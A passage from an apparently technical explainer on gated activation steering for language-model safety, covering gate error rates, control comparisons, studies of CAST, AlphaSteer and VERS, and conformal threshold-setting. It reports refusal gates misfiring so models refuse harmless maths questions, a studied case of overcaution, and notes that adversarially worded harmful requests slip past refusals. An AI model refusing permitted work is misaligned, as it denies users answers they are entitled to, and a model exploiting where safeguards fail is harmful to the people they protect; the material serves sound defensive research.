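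The same experiments roughly compare hard and graded gates. Without GAPS, DSAS beat CAST at reducing toxicity in Gemma but lost to it in Qwen. When the task was to stop the models from mentioning a given concept, CAST did better in Gemma and DSAS did better in Qwen. The two methods also respond to different signals, so even a consistent winner would have been weak evidence about whether hard or graded gates work better.

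The costs give a better reason for choosing. Let $g$ be the strength of the intervention between 0 and 1. If both the harm prevented and the damage done grow in proportion to $g$, the expected loss is a straight line in $g$, and the best strength is always 0 or 1. A switch is then ideal. But a small push may do very little damage. If the damage grows with the square of $g$ while the benefit stays proportional, the best strength is

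$$g = \frac{p\,eH}{2(1-p)\,C}$$

up to a maximum of 1. This gives half strength at the break-even probability and full strength once the odds of harm are twice as high. A dial would then be better than a switch. Which case applies is an empirical matter, and a developer can find out by measuring benefit and damage at several strengths.

The false-intervention rate is harder to define for a dial than for a switch, where it is a simple count. *Dr. No*'s gate opens slightly on every input, so its rate would be 100% unless the developer counted anything below, say, 20% strength as closed. The pushes below that threshold would still happen, and over a million mostly harmless requests they could do more damage in total than the occasional full push. A developer who needs a stated error rate will usually be better off with a switch, or with a dial that drops to exactly zero below a threshold.

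### One check or many

A gate that reads only the prompt makes one decision per request, so its error rates are per request. It also adds little running time, about 1% for *Dr. No*'s gate and steering together. But it can't react to anything that first appears in the answer. An innocent-looking prompt can still lead to a harmful response, particularly when the model works as an agent and reads new material as it goes.

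Checking at every token solves this problem but gives the gate many more chances to open by mistake. If each token independently had a 0.1% chance of a false opening, a 500-token answer would have a 39% chance of at least one. Scores at neighbouring tokens are strongly related, so the true figure would be lower, but the rate per token is still the wrong number to report. The damage also depends on what happens after the gate opens. CAST keeps steering for the rest of the response, while GAPS decides again at each step and can stop.

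Repeated checks create a second difficulty because steering changes the activations that the gate reads next. Developers normally train the probe on unsteered text, so the probe's scores can drift once steering begins. Testing the gate on recorded, unsteered responses will miss this drift.

Other gates close when activations are unlike those in the calibration data. Still others apply the intervention first and keep it only if it seems to help.

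### Testing whether the gate selects

A steered model usually does less damage with a gate than without one, but even a random gate could achieve this by reducing the amount of steering. The natural control for testing whether a gate picks the right inputs is therefore a random gate that opens equally often. If the real gate does no better, its score contributes nothing. In the running example, the gate opens on 10,890 of the million requests, for a net saving of 62,010. A random gate with the same rate would catch about 11 harmful requests and steer about 10,879 harmless ones, for a net loss of roughly 10,000.

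In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) ran this control on a method for shortening the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B. Models like this often stop to recheck their work, and most of the rechecking changes nothing. VERS discourages it by adding a fixed vector at paragraph breaks. But some checks correct a mistake, so Vitenko trained a probe to predict at each break whether a useful check was about to start. A high score closed the gate for that break and the next three.

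The probe separated positive from negative cases well on questions kept out of training, with an AUROC (the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one) of 0.84. The control skipped steering at randomly placed blocks of four breaks, adjusted so that both versions left about 28% of breaks unsteered. On 400 hard mathematics questions, accuracy was 86.75% with the probe gate and 87.75% with random skipping. This difference could easily be chance, since the 95% interval for the probe gate relative to random skipping runs from 2.7 points worse to 0.6 points better. The probe gate also saved fewer tokens, 20.1% against 29.5%.

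Counts of the checks that survived in a sample of 200 responses per method help to explain the failure:

| Method | Useful checks per response | Redundant checks per response |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.74 | 21.1 |
| Steering with no gate | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| Random skipping | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| Probe gate | 0.48 | 7.6 |

The gate preserved twice as many useful checks as random skipping did, but also 2.6 times as many redundant ones. Only about 0.5% of paragraph breaks came before a useful check. At the chosen threshold, the probe flagged 10% of breaks and caught 37% of the useful checks, which implies that only about 2% of its flags were right. Each flag then left four breaks unsteered, often at the start of a long stretch of doubt. The probe also flagged 12% of breaks during steering, against 10% on unsteered text, a small example of the drift described above.

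The VERS result shows that a probe can be much better than chance at its own task and still make a gate that is no better than chance. Nobody would have noticed this without the random control. The result doesn't imply that gates on refusal steering are useless, because VERS is a method for saving tokens, and its gate was unusual in that it paused otherwise constant steering to protect rare good moments.

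### Matching the cost

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) report a more favourable result in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They steered three models towards saying "I don't know" on factual questions. They measured benefit as the increase in such answers on questions where the model had been wrong and inconsistent across repeated attempts, and harm as the increase on questions it had been getting right. Their gate opened when a probe reading the last token of the prompt predicted that the model couldn't answer correctly.

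Adding the gate reduced both the benefit and the cost. To find out whether this was more than a weaker dose of the same thing, they compared it with ungated steering at a lower strength, chosen so that both did the same damage to correct answers. All figures in the table are in percentage points:

| | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of ungated steering at full strength | 44 | 30 | 18 |
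| Its cost | 7 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Benefit with the probe gate | 29 | 25 | 17 |
| Its cost | 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Benefit of ungated steering at the gate's cost | 25 | 12 | 15 |

The gate did better in all three models, by a wide margin in Qwen and narrowly in the others. Sadeghi and Becker had also set a stricter test in advance: the gate had to keep at least 80% of the full benefit with no more than half the side effects. It passed only in Qwen. In LLaMA it lost too much of the benefit. In Gemma it removed too little of the side effects, although these were so small that the result depended on one question out of 644.

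A much simpler gate, based on how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the first token of its answer, passed the test in LLaMA and failed in the other two models. In LLaMA it did better than the probe, using only the model's ordinary output. A developer who compared the probe only with ungated steering would have missed this and concluded that reading activations was worthwhile in LLaMA.

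It's safer to choose the vectors for reading and pushing separately. In the same experiments, the best direction for detecting truthfulness changed the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of averages did, at the same level of disturbance to unrelated text. To see why, suppose the true and false groups differ by 2 on one number and by 1 on another, and the variance within each group is 4 on the first and 0.25 on the second. A good detector divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 4, so it relies almost entirely on the second number, whereas a push along the difference of averages mostly moves the first. The gap isn't universal, since for sentiment the best detector steered about as well as the difference of averages.

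### Changing the direction and keeping the gate

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) varied the steering direction while keeping the gate fixed. They studied small simulated agents that ask "Which draft do you mean?" even when only one draft fits the request. Their gate combines two probes at the last token of the prompt and opens only if one indicates that the request is clear and the other that the model is about to ask anyway. The intervention then changes the activation once, at that token.

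In three runs on Qwen2.5-3B, this cut the number of failures in 200 new episodes from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. Justified questions about ambiguous requests fell by only two to four out of about 93. Two other directions, used with the same gate, had no effect. Instructing the model not to ask unnecessary questions made the problem worse.

The result was different in the second model, gemma-2-2b. One control direction came from the contrast between telling the model always to ask and telling it never to ask. With the same gate, it reduced the simulated supervisor's workload by 89%, compared with 63% for the direction learned from the agent's own failures. The two directions overlap considerably in this model (their cosine is about 0.5) but are almost unrelated in Qwen. Zavattari and colleagues concluded that "selectivity lives in the gate" and that the best direction depends on the model.

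This conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison supports its claim about the direction better than its claim about the gate. Swapping directions under a fixed gate shows that the direction is replaceable in gemma, but showing that the gate does the selecting requires changing the gate. The survival of justified questions is indirect evidence that it does, because a random gate should have suppressed them at about the same rate as unjustified ones, provided that the push works equally well on both. The gate also opened on 2 of 36 unrelated test items. Zavattari and colleagues regard this as essentially never, but a rate of 5.6% on the harmless requests in the running example would mean about 55,000 false interventions, and 36 items are too few to rule that out.

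The two-probe design is still a good idea for safety. A gate that combined a probe for harmfulness with a probe for whether the model is about to comply would open only when the intervention could prevent a harmful response.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

AUROC is also the share of harmful requests caught, averaged over all false-intervention rates from 0 to 100%. A gate that must keep its false-intervention rate below 1% uses only a small part of that range, so its AUROC may not reflect the share it catches there.

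One hypothetical probe scores half of all harmful requests above every harmless one, and the other half have the same score distribution as harmless requests. Its AUROC is 0.75. A second probe spreads all harmful requests evenly among the top 10% of harmless scores, for an AUROC of 0.95. At a false-intervention rate of 1%, the first probe detects just over half of the harmful requests and the second detects 10%. Under the weights assumed earlier, the second probe has no useful threshold, because its likelihood ratio never exceeds 10 and acting is worthwhile only above 12.5.

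A better rule requires a minimum performance at the threshold the gate will use. In REACT, another gated steering method, a site in the model qualifies only if the gate's false-positive rate on benign prompts is at most 5% and its recall on harmful ones is at least 60%. One site failed to qualify. But these limits would be too loose for the running example, where a gate that only just met them would catch 600 harmful requests and steer 49,950 harmless ones, for a net loss of 1,950.

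A probe can also score well without detecting harm. It learns whatever separates its two training groups, and harm may be only one of the differences. CAST's harmful prompts were machine-generated to fit a list of categories, while its harmless ones came from a general collection of instructions. The groups differ in topic, style and probably length, as well as in harmfulness. A vector that picked up resemblance to the harmful collection, rather than harm itself, would do well in training and on a test set drawn from similar sources. Nobody has shown that CAST's vector has this flaw, but its main test couldn't reveal it.

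Other experiments give clearer signs of the problem. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, the model had already declined 68% to 92% of the questions labelled "no correct answer", so the "unknown" direction mostly separates questions the model declines from those it gets right. In *Dr. No*, a single feature reached an AUROC of 0.998 on the data used to find it. On new data, the signal was strongest when the image, question and options didn't fit together, and weakest when only the correct option was missing. In that last case, steering raised the share of question pairs handled correctly from 24.6% to 30.2%, while rejecting low-confidence answers reached 41.3%.

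Zavattari and colleagues took more precautions than most. They paired each clear request with an ambiguous one that has exactly the same wording and differs only in the list of available items, so a probe can't distinguish them using the instruction alone. They also trained a classifier on the prompt text alone. On Qwen, it predicted whether the model would ask for clarification with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, nearly matching the probe's 1.0. They therefore put little weight on the probe's accuracy and relied on what happened when they changed the activations.

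A safety gate can be tested with pairs of prompts that share most of their words but differ in whether the request is harmful, such as how to kill a process on a computer and how to kill a person. If the scores from the gate's probe barely change between the two, the probe is responding to the shared words.

### The minimum set of controls

Before relying on a gate, a developer should measure its two error rates at the chosen threshold, on inputs kept out of training. The harmless inputs should include ordinary traffic as well as prompts that merely sound harmful, and at least some of the test data should come from a source that played no part in building the probe. Five comparisons then cover the main ways in which a gate can look better than it is:

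| Compare the gated intervention with | Keep equal | What a tie would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | The inputs | The whole system has no benefit |
| An intervention that is always on, but weaker | Damage to inputs that need no intervention | The gate is just a way of steering less |
| A random gate | How often it opens, and for how long each time | The score does not help to choose inputs |
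| A gate that uses only the text or the output probabilities | The false-intervention rate | Reading activations adds nothing |
| A random direction behind the same gate | The size of the push, or its side effects | Any disturbance would have worked as well |

Each comparison with random directions depends on matching them to the steering direction. Zavattari and colleagues point out that their random directions moved the activations very little, so those runs tested the intervention machinery but didn't show what an equally large random push would do. Sadeghi and Becker instead matched random pushes to the steering direction by their side effects, and found that the random pushes also made the models say "I don't know" more often on uncertain errors, by 1 to 9 points. Without this comparison, readers would have credited the steering direction with changes that almost any push could cause.

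The developer should fix the pass mark before running the comparisons and use enough inputs to detect any difference large enough to matter. Vitenko's 400 questions, with four answers each, left an uncertainty of about 1.7 points either way. A gate for rare harmful requests may need to be accurate to a tenth of a point on harmless traffic, and confirming that takes at least thousands of harmless examples.

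## What happens when the gate is wrong

The two error rates measure how often a gate is wrong but not how much damage each mistake does. A false opening may turn a good answer into a refusal, garble it, or barely change it. A missed request may or may not lead to a harmful answer. The break-even calculation assumed a fixed amount of damage for each kind of error, but in practice the damage varies widely with the steering vector, the model and the input.

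### A gate that opened on mathematics

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, ran CAST, the gate that compares a prompt's activations with a condition vector, as a baseline for a method of their own. They tested three models on 100 questions each from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They also used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly, or for XSTest the share of prompts answered at all, before and after adding CAST:

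| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45% → 0% | 67% → 0% | 44% → 0% |
| GSM8K | 81% → 0% | 96% → 0% | 79% → 0% |
| XSTest | 92.4% → 90.0% | 97.2% → 93.6% | 82.0% → 76.4% |

To find the cause, Sheng and colleagues plotted the gate's scores for Llama. The gate opened whenever the score fell below a threshold, and most of the mathematics questions scored below it, as did the harmful prompts. The refusal vector then acted on those mathematics questions too, and the model declined to answer them.

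The XSTest results barely changed, so a developer who tested the gate only on harmless prompts that sound alarming would have approved it. Suppose that 3% of the harmless requests in the running example are mathematics questions and that the gate opens on all of them. That adds about 30,000 false interventions to the 9,990 already counted, and the net saving falls from 62,010 to about 32,000.

When the gate opens by mistake, the model sometimes gives a confused reply instead of a clear refusal. One user asked how kickball is played so that friends couldn't take advantage of them. Qwen with CAST apologised and made a muddled comment about the phrase "take advantage of you", while the unmodified model explained the rules.

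The damage also depends on the vector the gate controls. Sheng and colleagues applied their refusal vector to every prompt, without a gate. Llama still answered 37% of the MATH questions and 65% of the GSM8K questions correctly, although it answered only 4% of the XSTest prompts. Qwen's scores fell from 67% to 2% on MATH and from 96% to 1% on GSM8K. With that vector, a false opening on a mathematics question would usually do little harm in Llama and almost always ruin the answer in Qwen. A developer should therefore measure the harm from false openings by forcing the gate open on several kinds of harmless input, instead of assuming it is the same for all of them.

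### Why tests of CAST disagree

Lee and colleagues found that CAST barely increased refusals of harmless prompts, but they tested it on the same kind of everyday instructions they used to build it. CAST's grid search finds a threshold that separates those instructions from harmful prompts, but it doesn't control how inputs unlike either group score.

Whether the gate opens above or below the threshold may also matter. A gate that opens on low scores will open on any prompt that has little in common with the condition vector. If mathematics questions scored low only because they were unfamiliar, a gate that opened on high scores would have stayed closed on them. That explanation is a guess, but a developer can easily check whether a gate opens on unfamiliar inputs.

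Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, built their own version of CAST and tested it much closer to the boundary. For each model they collected 50 harmful requests that it had actually answered. A language model then wrote variations on each request, including five harmless prompts with the same structure and five that reused its harmful words. They also ran MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and repeated everything with the same refusal vector and no gate. All figures are changes in percentage points from the unmodified model:

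| | MMLU, with CAST | MMLU, no gate | Refusals of harmless look-alikes, with CAST | Refusals of harmless look-alikes, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −3.4 | −20.8 | +16.2 | +31.8 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.2 | −21.6 | +7.8 | +36.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.1 | −6.2 | +26.3 | +49.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.5 | −17.2 | +22.0 | +70.4 |

Dividing the damage with the gate by the damage without it gives a rough estimate of how often the gate opened, assuming each opening did about the same damage. For Llama, the estimate is about 1% of MMLU questions and just over half of the harmless look-alikes, so a general ability test like MMLU would have missed nearly all of these errors.

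The same method on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, failed on every mathematics question in one study and lost almost nothing on a knowledge test in another. The studies used different test questions, and Canesse and colleagues did not run MATH or GSM8K. The gates also differed. Canesse and colleagues built the condition vector from 1,500 pairs of prompts, using harmful prompts from their own collection, and chose the threshold on validation data that included harmless prompts resembling harmful ones. That should have made the gate less likely to fire on such harmless prompts, but it would not obviously keep the gate from firing on mathematics questions.

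A third set of results shows how unstable the search for a threshold can be. *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used CAST as a baseline on six models and five categories of harm. With a gate for requests about crime, Llama 3.2 1B refused 48.6% of harmless prompts and 65.4% of harmful ones. Steering with no gate gave the same figures, so this gate was probably always open. With a gate for hate speech, the same model refused only 1.0% of harmless prompts. The crime gate had the opposite problem in Llama 3.2 3B, where it left refusals of harmless prompts at 0.6% but raised refusals of harmful ones only from 25.4% to 41.2%, compared with 75.2% for steering with no gate.

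These results limit the original claim more than they contradict it. CAST can be very selective on inputs like those used to build it, but a developer has to check each new gate on each kind of traffic it will handle.

### When the direction of the push is inferred

Some interventions have to determine what to steer the model towards, as well as whether to act. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, studied this with yes/no questions about six traits, such as conscientiousness. Steering should make the model give the answer that matches the trait, which is "yes" for some questions and "no" for others. A small classifier predicts the matching answer from the prompt. The gate then tries steering one layer, two layers and so on, up to five, and stops when another layer no longer makes the predicted answer more likely.

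On 2,400 test questions for two eight-billion-parameter models, the classifier predicted the wrong answer 82 times, or 3.4%. A wrong prediction affected only the number of layers steered, not the direction of the push, because the steering vector is the same either way. If the push is moving the model towards the correct answer, a wrong prediction makes the push look like it is failing, so the gate tends to stop early and some of the benefit is lost. A wrong prediction can do real damage only if the push is also going the wrong way, because the gate may then keep adding layers.

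The measured damage was small. In the worst of the 12 combinations of model and trait, about one answer in 100 changed from right to wrong, and steering had a positive net effect in all 12. Of 206 questions on which a model strongly favoured the wrong answer, 155 stayed wrong under every method of choosing layers that Nelwan and Wicaksono tried. Steering in the wrong direction likewise has little effect on a model that is equally sure of a right answer.

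Sign errors could have done harm if the prediction had determined the sign of the vector, because each error would have pushed the model directly away from the intended answer. The same experiments give some idea of how bad misdirected pushes can be. When Nelwan and Wicaksono steered a fixed set of five layers on every question, they spoiled 249 right answers and corrected only 228 wrong ones, even though they had used the correct answers to choose the layers.

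### Steering that loosens refusals

In the cases so far, a gate that opened wrongly deprived the user of a good answer. The risk is different when the intervention makes a model less likely to refuse. Developers use this kind of steering to reduce over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests that sound dangerous. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested five such methods on four models. All five accounted for harmful requests when building the vector, so that the model would keep refusing them.

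The methods mostly worked as intended on harmless requests. To see what else they changed, Goyal and Daumé measured safety as one minus a harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, a classifier of harmful content. They did this for ordinary harmful requests and for the same kind of request with adversarial wording. The ranges below cover the five methods:

| | Ordinary wording: safety before | Change | Adversarial wording: safety before | Change |
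|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

On ordinary harmful requests, safety changed little in 16 of the 20 combinations and fell by 0.07 to 0.10 in the other four. With adversarial wording, it fell in all 20. Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that adversarially worded harmful requests had activations much closer to those of harmless requests, so a push that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also makes it more willing to answer these harmful ones.

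Experiments that steer every prompt don't show what would happen with a gate, but we can infer one way a gate might fail. A gate meant to open when the model is about to refuse a harmless request could easily open on a harmful request in adversarial wording, because the two produce similar activations. The intervention may then remove a correct refusal.

That error could do more harm than the average drop suggests. With the linear-probe method, Llama 3.1 8B's safety score on adversarial wording fell from 0.55 to 0.25. If these scores are roughly the share of safe responses, steering made more than half of the previously safe responses unsafe. The responses that were already unsafe could not get much worse. A gate that opens only when the model is about to refuse would apply steering to the cases where it can do the most harm.

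This changes the threshold considerably. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $B$ the benefit of answering a harmless request that the model would have refused, and $\delta$ the chance that opening the gate turns a safe response to a harmful request into an unsafe one. Opening is worthwhile when $(1-p)B > p\,\delta H$, or:

$$p < \frac{B}{B + \delta H}$$

With $B = 1$ and $H = 100$, the limit is about 9% for ordinary wording (0.97 to 0.87, so $\delta$ is about 0.10) and 1.8% for adversarial wording ($\delta$ about 0.55). A developer who measured safety only on ordinary wording would open this gate far too readily.

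### A gate that wrongly stays closed

When the gate misses a harmful request, the damage depends on the model's own safety training, whose effect varies widely by topic. In Kasliwal and colleagues' tests, the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B refused 61.8% of requests involving hate speech, 42.2% about crime, 12.2% for health advice and 4.4% for legal advice. Developers may not have trained the model to refuse legal questions at all, so a service that wants to block them depends almost entirely on its gate.

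In the running example, the gate misses 100 harmful requests. If they were all hate speech and the model refused them at its usual rate, 38 would get a harmful answer. If they were all requests for legal advice, about 96 would get an answer the service's operator wanted to prevent, though most of those answers would presumably do less harm. The missed-intervention rate would be the same in both cases.

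The unmodified model's usual refusal rate probably overstates how often it will refuse the harmful requests that the gate misses, because gates and models tend to miss the same requests. Adversarial wording makes both failures more likely. Across the seven kinds of adversarial prompt that Sheng and colleagues used, the unmodified Llama model refused about 49% of prompts on average, Gemma 25% and Qwen 21%. A developer should therefore run the unmodified model on just the harmful test prompts for which the gate stayed closed, and count the harmful answers.

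A model can fail to refuse a harmful request because the gate missed it or because the push was too weak. Canesse and colleagues' harmful test set contained requests that each model had answered, plus paraphrases and other close variants. Gemma 3 4B refused 58.5% of these with CAST and 87.1% with the same vector always on. If the vector works as well when the gate opens as when it is always on, about 29 points of CAST's failures came from the gate staying closed, and a better gate could fix them. Fixing the other 13 points would take a stronger or better vector.

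### Weaker pushes for doubtful cases

A developer can also accept that the gate will sometimes be wrong and try to reduce the harm done each time it opens by mistake. The obvious way is to apply a weaker intervention to inputs with borderline scores.

AdaSteer, which Canesse and colleagues also tested, sets the strength of a refusal vector for each prompt based on the position of the prompt's activation. It uses a second vector to counteract refusal on prompts that the model should answer. All four models refused more of the harmful prompts with AdaSteer than with CAST, and three refused fewer of the harmless look-alikes. But accuracy on ordinary questions, measured by MMLU, fell by 2.5 to 11.9 points with AdaSteer, compared with 0.1 to 3.4 points with CAST. A likely reason is that AdaSteer's steering strength rarely reaches zero, even on ordinary questions.

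A weaker intervention can also be ineffective. Sheng and colleagues found that Llama refused 2% of one set of adversarially worded prompts when their method's strength was 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5. When refusals rise this steeply, reducing the strength by a fifth on a doubtful request loses nearly all of the benefit.

MERA makes only the smallest shift needed to meet its threshold, so a mistake on an input just over the threshold does little harm. An input that the probe wrongly scores far over the threshold still gets a large shift. Limiting the shift this way would probably have helped CAST on mathematics only if the scores had been close to the threshold.

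### A push that vanishes on harmless inputs

AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues' own method, tries to make the push close to zero on harmless inputs by construction. Instead of adding a fixed vector, it multiplies the activation by a matrix $\Delta$ and adds the result:

$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda \Delta h$$

The matrix should make $\Delta h$ zero for a harmless activation and equal to a refusal vector $r$ for a harmful one.

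To meet the condition for harmless inputs, collect the activations of many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix $H_b$. For any direction $u$ of length one,

$$u^\top H_b H_b^\top u = \lVert H_b^\top u \rVert^2,$$

which is the sum of the squares of the harmless activations' components along $u$. If this is zero, no harmless activation in the sample has any component in that direction. The directions with this property form the null space of the sample (strictly, its left null space). They are the eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^\top$ with eigenvalue zero. Putting them in the columns of a matrix $\hat{U}$ gives a projection

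$$P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top, \qquad P H_b = 0.$$

$P$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies outside the span of the harmless sample, so any matrix of the form $\Delta = \tilde{\Delta}P$ maps every activation in that sample to exactly zero.

The remaining freedom goes into the condition for harmful inputs. Let $H_m$ contain harmful activations and let $R$ contain a copy of $r$ for each of them. AlphaSteer chooses $\tilde{\Delta}$ to minimise

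$$\lVert \tilde{\Delta} P H_m - R \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert \tilde{\Delta} P \rVert^2,$$

where the second term discourages overfitting. Setting the derivative to zero, and using the fact that $P$ is symmetric and $P^2 = P$, gives

$$\tilde{\Delta} = R H_m^\top P \left( P H_m H_m^\top P + \alpha P \right)^{+},$$

where $+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the inverse for matrices that don't have one.

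Since every column of $R$ is the same vector, this simplifies to $\Delta = r w^\top$ for some vector of weights $w$. The update is then

$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda (w \cdot h)\, r.$$

AlphaSteer therefore adds a fixed refusal vector scaled by a linear probe's score. Training makes that score zero on harmless examples and close to one on harmful ones. Unlike the outputs of the gates described earlier, the score can fall below zero or rise above one.

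Suppose activations have two entries and every harmless activation in the sample is a multiple of $(1, 0)$. A harmful activation is $(3, 2)$, and the refusal vector is $r = (1, 4)$. Ignoring the penalty on overfitting, the weights are $w = (0, 0.5)$. The harmful activation scores 1 and gets the full refusal vector, while a harmless $(5, 0)$ scores 0 and stays unchanged. But a new harmless prompt with activation $(5, 0.2)$ scores 0.1 and gets a tenth of the vector, and one with activation $(5, 2)$ scores 1 and gets all of it.

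Real activations don't have such a clean null space. Sheng and colleagues used nearly 15,000 harmless prompts, and activations from that many prompts will normally span all of the roughly 4,000 dimensions. They therefore treat the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero, so the push on harmless inputs is small rather than exactly zero, even for prompts in the sample.

### How well the constraint works

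The results were much better than those of applying the same vector to everything. "Utility" is the average score on four tests of harmless use, including MATH, GSM8K and XSTest:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts refused, no steering | 49% | 21% | 25% |
| With AlphaSteer | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| With the vector on every prompt | 100% | 100% | 99% |
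| Utility, no steering | 67.1 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| With AlphaSteer | 67.3 | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| With the vector on every prompt | 29.1 | 19.7 | 2.4 |

In Qwen and Gemma, the constraint removed about 97% of the damage to harmless use, and in Llama it left no measurable damage. A developer could also put this kind of push behind an ordinary gate. If it reduced the damage per false intervention from 1 to 0.1, the gate's 9,990 false interventions in the running example would do as much damage as 999 did before. The net saving would rise to 71,001, the same as for a gate with a tenth of the false-intervention rate. The break-even probability would also fall from 1.2% to about 0.12%, so it would make sense to open the gate more often.

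The share of eigenvalues treated as zero works somewhat like a threshold. Raising it from 60% to 99% in Llama increased refusals of adversarial prompts from 93% to 99%, but cut utility from 67.3 to 42.1. Lowering it to 10% left utility intact but reduced those refusals to 82%. The constraint doesn't remove the trade-off between the two kinds of error, although a wide range of settings did well on both in these tests.

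### Dependence on the harmless sample

The guarantee covers only activations in the span of the sample. When Sheng and colleagues cut the sample for Llama to 3,000 harmless prompts, utility fell from 67.3 to 52.9, and the share of XSTest prompts the model answered fell from 91% to 58%. With 1,000 prompts, utility fell further but refusals of adversarial prompts rose to nearly 100%, so a developer who looked only at safety results would have preferred the smallest sample.

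To measure how well a sample covers a new harmless activation $b$, they use the share of its squared length that lies in the sample's main directions:

$$\text{coverage}(b) = \frac{\lVert P_k b \rVert^2}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

Here $P_k$ projects onto the $k$ directions in which the sample varies most. With the full sample, average coverage of the test prompts was between 0.96 and 0.99, depending on the layer. Coverage uses squared lengths, so even at a coverage of 0.96, the part of an activation outside these directions is a fifth as long as the whole activation, since $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$. Whether that part produces a noticeable push depends on how much of it lines up with $w$.

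Sheng and colleagues also removed all the mathematics from the harmless sample, which makes the comparison with CAST fairer. Coverage of the mathematics questions fell from 0.97 to 0.92, but accuracy hardly changed. The largest drop was in Qwen, from 95% to 91% on GSM8K. AlphaSteer therefore handled a kind of question missing from its harmless sample, which CAST had failed to do.

Canesse and colleagues got less favourable results from their own implementation of AlphaSteer, which took its harmless prompts from two general collections. It reduced MMLU accuracy by 2.5 to 10.3 points, more than CAST did in each of the four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmless look-alikes that the model answered fell from 97% to 74%, and most of the loss came from prompts that shared the structure of a harmful request. In Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, the share fell from 99% to 75%.

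This may be because the sample contained few prompts laid out like these. The MMLU prompts gave five worked examples before each multiple-choice question, and many of the look-alikes may have kept the unusual format of the request they imitated. If so, the developer can fix this by adding harmless prompts in those formats and recomputing the matrix, which took Sheng and colleagues about 90 seconds for Llama. But they still have to know which kinds of harmless request are missing from the sample.

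## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A developer can also use a sample of harmless requests to set the gate's threshold. For a false-intervention rate of at most 5%, they could score the sample and set the threshold at the score that 5% of the requests exceed. But the sample is finite, so the rate on new requests may be higher than 5%. Conformal prediction corrects for this by moving the threshold slightly, and the correction works for any score and any distribution of requests.

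Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, traces the method to two papers from 1999, including *Machine-learning applications of algorithmic randomness* by Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders. The early version repeated the whole computation for every new example. Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues (2002), in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*, avoided this by setting aside part of the labelled data for calibration. Their version, now called split conformal prediction, suits a gate because the developer computes the threshold only once.

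### The recipe

Suppose that higher scores are more suspicious and that each request gets one score. The developer finishes training the probe, chooses a cap $\alpha$ on the false-intervention rate, and collects $n$ harmless requests that played no part in the training. The rest takes four steps:

1. Score the $n$ requests.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
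4. Use the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold $t$, and open the gate only on scores above it.

With $n = 199$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is $200 \times 0.95 = 190$. The threshold is the 190th smallest calibration score, and nine scores lie above it.

The extra 1 in the formula matters most for small samples. With 100 requests, the formula sets the threshold at the 96th smallest score, which gives an average false-intervention rate of just under 5%. Without the extra 1, the threshold would be the 95th smallest score, and the average rate would be 5.9%.

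### Why the bound holds

The proof assumes only that the calibration requests and the new harmless request are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from the same traffic are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from one pool.

Papadopoulos and colleagues imagine generating the data in two stages. The first stage produces $n+1$ examples in no particular order. The second puts them in a random order, and the last one becomes the new example. Every order is equally likely, so if there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is above $k$, and there are $n+1-k$ such ranks:

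$$P(s_{n+1} > t) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The inequality holds because $k$ is at least $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$. In the example, the gate opens for ten of the 200 ranks, which is exactly 5%. Ties can only lower the probability.

This argument holds whatever the score measures. A gate that scored requests at random would also meet the cap, by opening on about 5% of harmless requests and about 5% of harmful ones. Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point about prediction sets, where the guarantee always holds but a bad score makes it useless.

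The argument depends on the new request being interchangeable with the calibration requests. If the developer had trained the probe on the calibration requests, their scores would probably be lower than those of new harmless requests, and the threshold would be too low. A change in the traffic after calibration can also make the threshold too low.

### Capping misses instead

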